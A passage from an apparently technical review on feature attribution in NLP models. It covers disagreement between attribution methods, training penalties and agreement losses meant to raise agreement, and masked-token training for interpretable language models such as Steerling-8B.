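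A correct explanation may need more than a ranking of words. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either adjective alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the output by 1. Each adjective's score would have to be 0 to predict the single deletions, but the two scores would have to add up to 1 to predict the double deletion. No list with one number per word can do both, so a user who cares about every possible deletion needs the outputs themselves or an explanation that includes interactions between words.

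The reply also replaces the original question, because faithfulness concerns how a model reaches its output, and the effect of changing the input is only indirect evidence of that process. Like Lyu's two sorting algorithms, two models can respond identically to every change and still work differently. Experiments on the inputs alone can't tell such models apart, which matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model works but not to a developer who wants to know what will happen to the output.

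The standard is now a set of model runs, and attribution methods approximate their results with less computation. Developers who need many such explanations can run the deletions on a sample of texts, measure how well the attribution scores predict the effects of those deletions, and decide whether the errors are small enough for their purpose.

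## Can models be trained to make attributions agree?

If the errors are too large, developers can change the model instead of the attribution method. Some researchers train models so that different methods agree more closely. Others train models on masked text, so that masking a word to check its attribution score no longer gives the model an unfamiliar input.

### Keeping hidden vectors close to their words

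Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, suspected that attribution methods disagree for the same reason that attention explains recurrent networks poorly, namely that the hidden vectors in a text are too similar. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss to push the vectors apart. One version penalizes conicity, as Mohankumar and colleagues had done. The other, called tying, penalizes the distance between each hidden vector $h_i$ and the embedding $e_i$ of the word at that position:

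$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert^2$$

They tested both penalties on a BiLSTM with attention and on DistilBERT, using four two-class datasets: SST-2, IMDB, SUBJ (whether a text is subjective) and TREC (the kind of answer a question needs). The table gives the mean Kendall's τ over all pairs of four methods: DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP.

| Model and dataset | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
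|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SUBJ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM, TREC | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, SUBJ | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| DistilBERT, TREC | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Tying raised agreement in every row. For DistilBERT, the average τ rose from 0.17 to 0.30, meaning that two methods ordered 65% of token pairs the same way, up from 59%. Conicity was less reliable, as it hardly changed τ for DistilBERT on three of the four datasets and lowered it for the BiLSTM on SUBJ.

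The BiLSTM averages are inflated because DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP agree perfectly on that model even without a penalty. Leaving out this pair lowers the starting average on TREC from 0.37 to 0.24. Starting values also vary between studies. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a τ of 0.35 on the SST-2 BiLSTM here, whereas Neely and colleagues found 0.87 for the same pair, dataset and type of model. That gap is larger than the effect of either penalty on the SST-2 average, so details of training or implementation may matter more than the penalties.

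Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest version of each penalty that kept the F1 score within three points of the original model on validation data. This largely explains why neither penalty lowered the F1 score by more than three points. They also took the agreement figures from the last round of training and the F1 scores from the round with the best validation result, so the two sets of figures may describe different models.

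Their argument for a common cause is that the same penalties make attention more faithful. They rely on earlier studies for this claim, but part of the evidence for conicity in those studies was that attention agreed better with gradients. This makes the argument partly circular, because higher agreement is also what they are trying to explain.

They also recommend replacing τ with Pearson correlation, which gave higher values for nearly every pair of methods. But the two statistics have different scales. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation $r$, then

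$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

and an $r$ of 0.45 corresponds to a τ of 0.30. For DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP on the SUBJ BiLSTM, the reported values are 0.45 and 0.31. A higher Pearson correlation is therefore not in itself a sign that the methods agree better than τ suggested.

### Low agreement on easy texts

Jukić and colleagues expected methods to agree most on easy texts. They counted a text as easy if the model classified it correctly in all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so in two or three, and hard if it never did. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation between methods without a penalty and, after the arrow, with tying. The values appear to be for DistilBERT.

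| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.30 → 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

Without a penalty, agreement was lower on easy texts than on ambiguous ones in all four datasets. Most texts are presumably easy for an accurate classifier, so the lower agreement applies to most of its predictions.

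They suggest that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for its label, so small changes barely affect the output and gradient-based methods have little to measure. In the models without a penalty, the hidden representation did respond less to small changes in the embeddings when the model was more confident (a correlation of −0.39).

Jukić and colleagues hold that a single model should have a single faithful explanation, so they treat this disagreement as a failure of the methods. But some of the disagreement on easy texts could arise because their plentiful evidence is also redundant. In the review with "superb" and "wonderful", for example, leave-one-out and Shapley values gave different scores, though neither method made an error.

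### Agreement as a training objective

Tying improves agreement indirectly. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, put agreement into the loss itself. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the scores from two attribution methods, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1,E_2)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s$ is Spearman's correlation and $p$ is Pearson's. A larger λ gives agreement more weight relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before λ instead of a minus sign, presumably by mistake, because minimizing that loss would reward disagreement.

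Training requires differentiable scores, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. Their models were small networks for tabular data with six or seven features, not language models.

On the California Housing dataset, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods used in the loss rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it went from 56% to 79% (τ from 0.12 to 0.58). LIME and SHAP also agreed more on all three datasets as λ increased.

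The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with μ at 0.75 whenever the loss included agreement.

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a drop in accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, because below that point one could use the linear model and read its weights directly. By this standard, the drop is negligible on Bank Marketing, but on California Housing a λ of 0.5 removes about half of the network's advantage. When the loss used only Pearson correlation, accuracy on California Housing fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

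### A simpler model or a shared error?

Higher agreement could mean that the model has become simpler to describe. Tying could work this way in the BiLSTM. If the penalty were strong enough to make every hidden vector equal to its word's embedding, and the attention weights $\alpha_i$ were constant, the logit would be a sum with one term per word:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \theta^{\top} e_i$$

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would then give identical scores for the same baseline, because there would be no interactions to divide. In practice, attention weights still depend on the words and the penalty is weaker, so tying only pushes the model toward this case.

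Methods can also agree because they share an error. Training with a loss that includes gradients can change a model's gradients while hardly changing its outputs, and several methods compute their scores from those gradients. Even without such training, the gradient and leave-one-out both scored "superb" and "wonderful" at zero, although the two words together supplied most of the output.

To separate these possibilities, a test needs a correct answer that does not come from another attribution method. Researchers could plant a clue in the data, train models with and without the penalty, and confirm that both rely on the clue. If the methods agree more on the models trained with the penalty and also identify the clue more often, they have become more accurate. If only agreement increases, their errors have probably become more similar.

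Researchers need a separate check to tell whether the model has become simpler. For a text of ten tokens, they could run all 1,024 masked versions and measure how well a sum of one term per token fits the outputs. A better fit after training would mean the tokens interact less.

Jukić and colleagues discuss planted clues but object that these clues give the right answer for only a few inserted tokens. They acknowledge that evaluating methods by their agreement assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. Their evidence therefore does not distinguish between the two possibilities.

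Schwarzschild and colleagues came closer by doubling the number of features with random ones that carried no information about the label. They counted how often at least one of these ranked in a method's top five. With λ at 0.5, this happened less often in 12 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, the share fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. But on California Housing it rose for five of the six methods, including from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP. Higher agreement on that dataset evidently did not make SHAP better at ignoring useless features. The test also can't detect errors that the methods share in ranking the useful features.

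They also examined simplicity by fitting a linear function to the network's logits on random planes through the data. The error of the fit fell as λ increased, which suggests a more linear model. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone is not enough. This comparison is not decisive, because they measured the average absolute error, which depends on the size of the logits. Halving every logit halves the error without making the function more linear. Weight decay tends to shrink a network's outputs, so it may have reduced the error partly in this way.

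### Training on masked text

Another approach accepts that methods may disagree and tries to make their scores easier to check. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. An intervention is a specified change, such as replacing one token with a mask. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. First, the scores must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

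$$\bigl|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y\bigr| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output token $y$ and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change implied by the scores. If "lovely" has a score of 2.1 and the tolerance is 0.1, masking the word must lower the logit by 2.0 to 2.2. Madsen and colleagues call this condition agreement, but it concerns the match between the scores and the model's behaviour, not between methods. Second, training must have prepared the model for the changed inputs.

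This definition treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, and requires the user to state which changes matter. It does not provide a way to choose the family of interventions.

To meet the second condition, they built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it by replacing a random share of the tokens with a mask token and having the model predict the originals. The model therefore learns to treat a mask as missing information, which a standard next-token model never does. When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they also masked tokens in the prompts so that it would continue to treat masks this way.

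Scores can fail the first condition even with familiar masks. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it, which is a form of leave-one-out. But they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask embedding as the baseline. They give the path for one token and don't specify whether the other tokens also move. If only one token moves, the integral equals the leave-one-out score, which a single extra run of the model would also give. If all tokens move together, which is the standard method, the scores may differ from the effect of masking one word, as the "superb" and "wonderful" example showed.

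They also describe the path as passing through states the model saw in training. But in training the model saw only the two ends of the path, a mask and a real token, and not the mixtures of their embeddings in between.

Steerling-8B has a stronger guarantee for concepts than for tokens. Before producing an output, it breaks its internal representation into contributions from concepts, some with human-readable names and some without, plus a remainder. Each logit is exactly the sum of these contributions, so deleting one and holding the rest fixed changes the logit by the amount it contributed. An ordinary transformer still computes the concepts from the tokens, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the prompt's tokens. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts and do not measure how well token scores predict the effect of masking tokens.

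Steerling-8B is far larger than the classifiers in most studies of disagreement, and it was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens before instruction training. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that used two to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged 55.4%. These comparisons cannot isolate how much masking lowers performance, because the models also differ in data and computation. In the paper's controlled experiments, adding concepts lowered performance by a small amount that stayed constant as scale increased.

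Too much masking can do damage. During the main training run, the typical share of masked tokens rose towards 80%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall about halfway through. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with a more even spread of masking and more mathematics and code, raised accuracy from 29.8% to 46.4%.

Andreas Madsen and others had used the same idea in 2024 to create masked language models whose faithfulness can be measured. They introduced the masks during fine-tuning, when an existing model learns a particular task. This takes much less computation than training a language model from scratch, and anyone who can fine-tune a classifier can do it. They argue that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees, because it adjusts representations that have already formed.

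Both versions address the objection that perturbation tests use unfamiliar inputs, but not Ju's objection that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. Ju's objection applies even when the masked inputs are familiar.

### Explaining the retrained model

Training on masked text can change which words a model relies on. The earlier classifier reads only "Francisco", although "San" always accompanies it, so masking "Francisco" lowers its logit and masking "San" has no effect. If the developers then train it on masked texts, some will contain "San" without "Francisco", and the classifier will learn to use either word to give the right label. Masking one of them alone will then have no effect, so both will get a leave-one-out score of zero. These scores are accurate for the retrained model, as the earlier scores were for the original.

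Training a model to make its attributions agree can also change its predictions. Jukić and colleagues found that the tying penalty made DistilBERT less confident and its predictions more variable during training. Comparing the old and new models' predictions would reveal some differences, but even if the predictions matched, the two models might rely on different words.

Retraining is not a problem for developers who deploy the retrained model, because the explanations describe the system people will use. But an auditor who has to explain a decision an existing model has already made can't substitute a retrained one.
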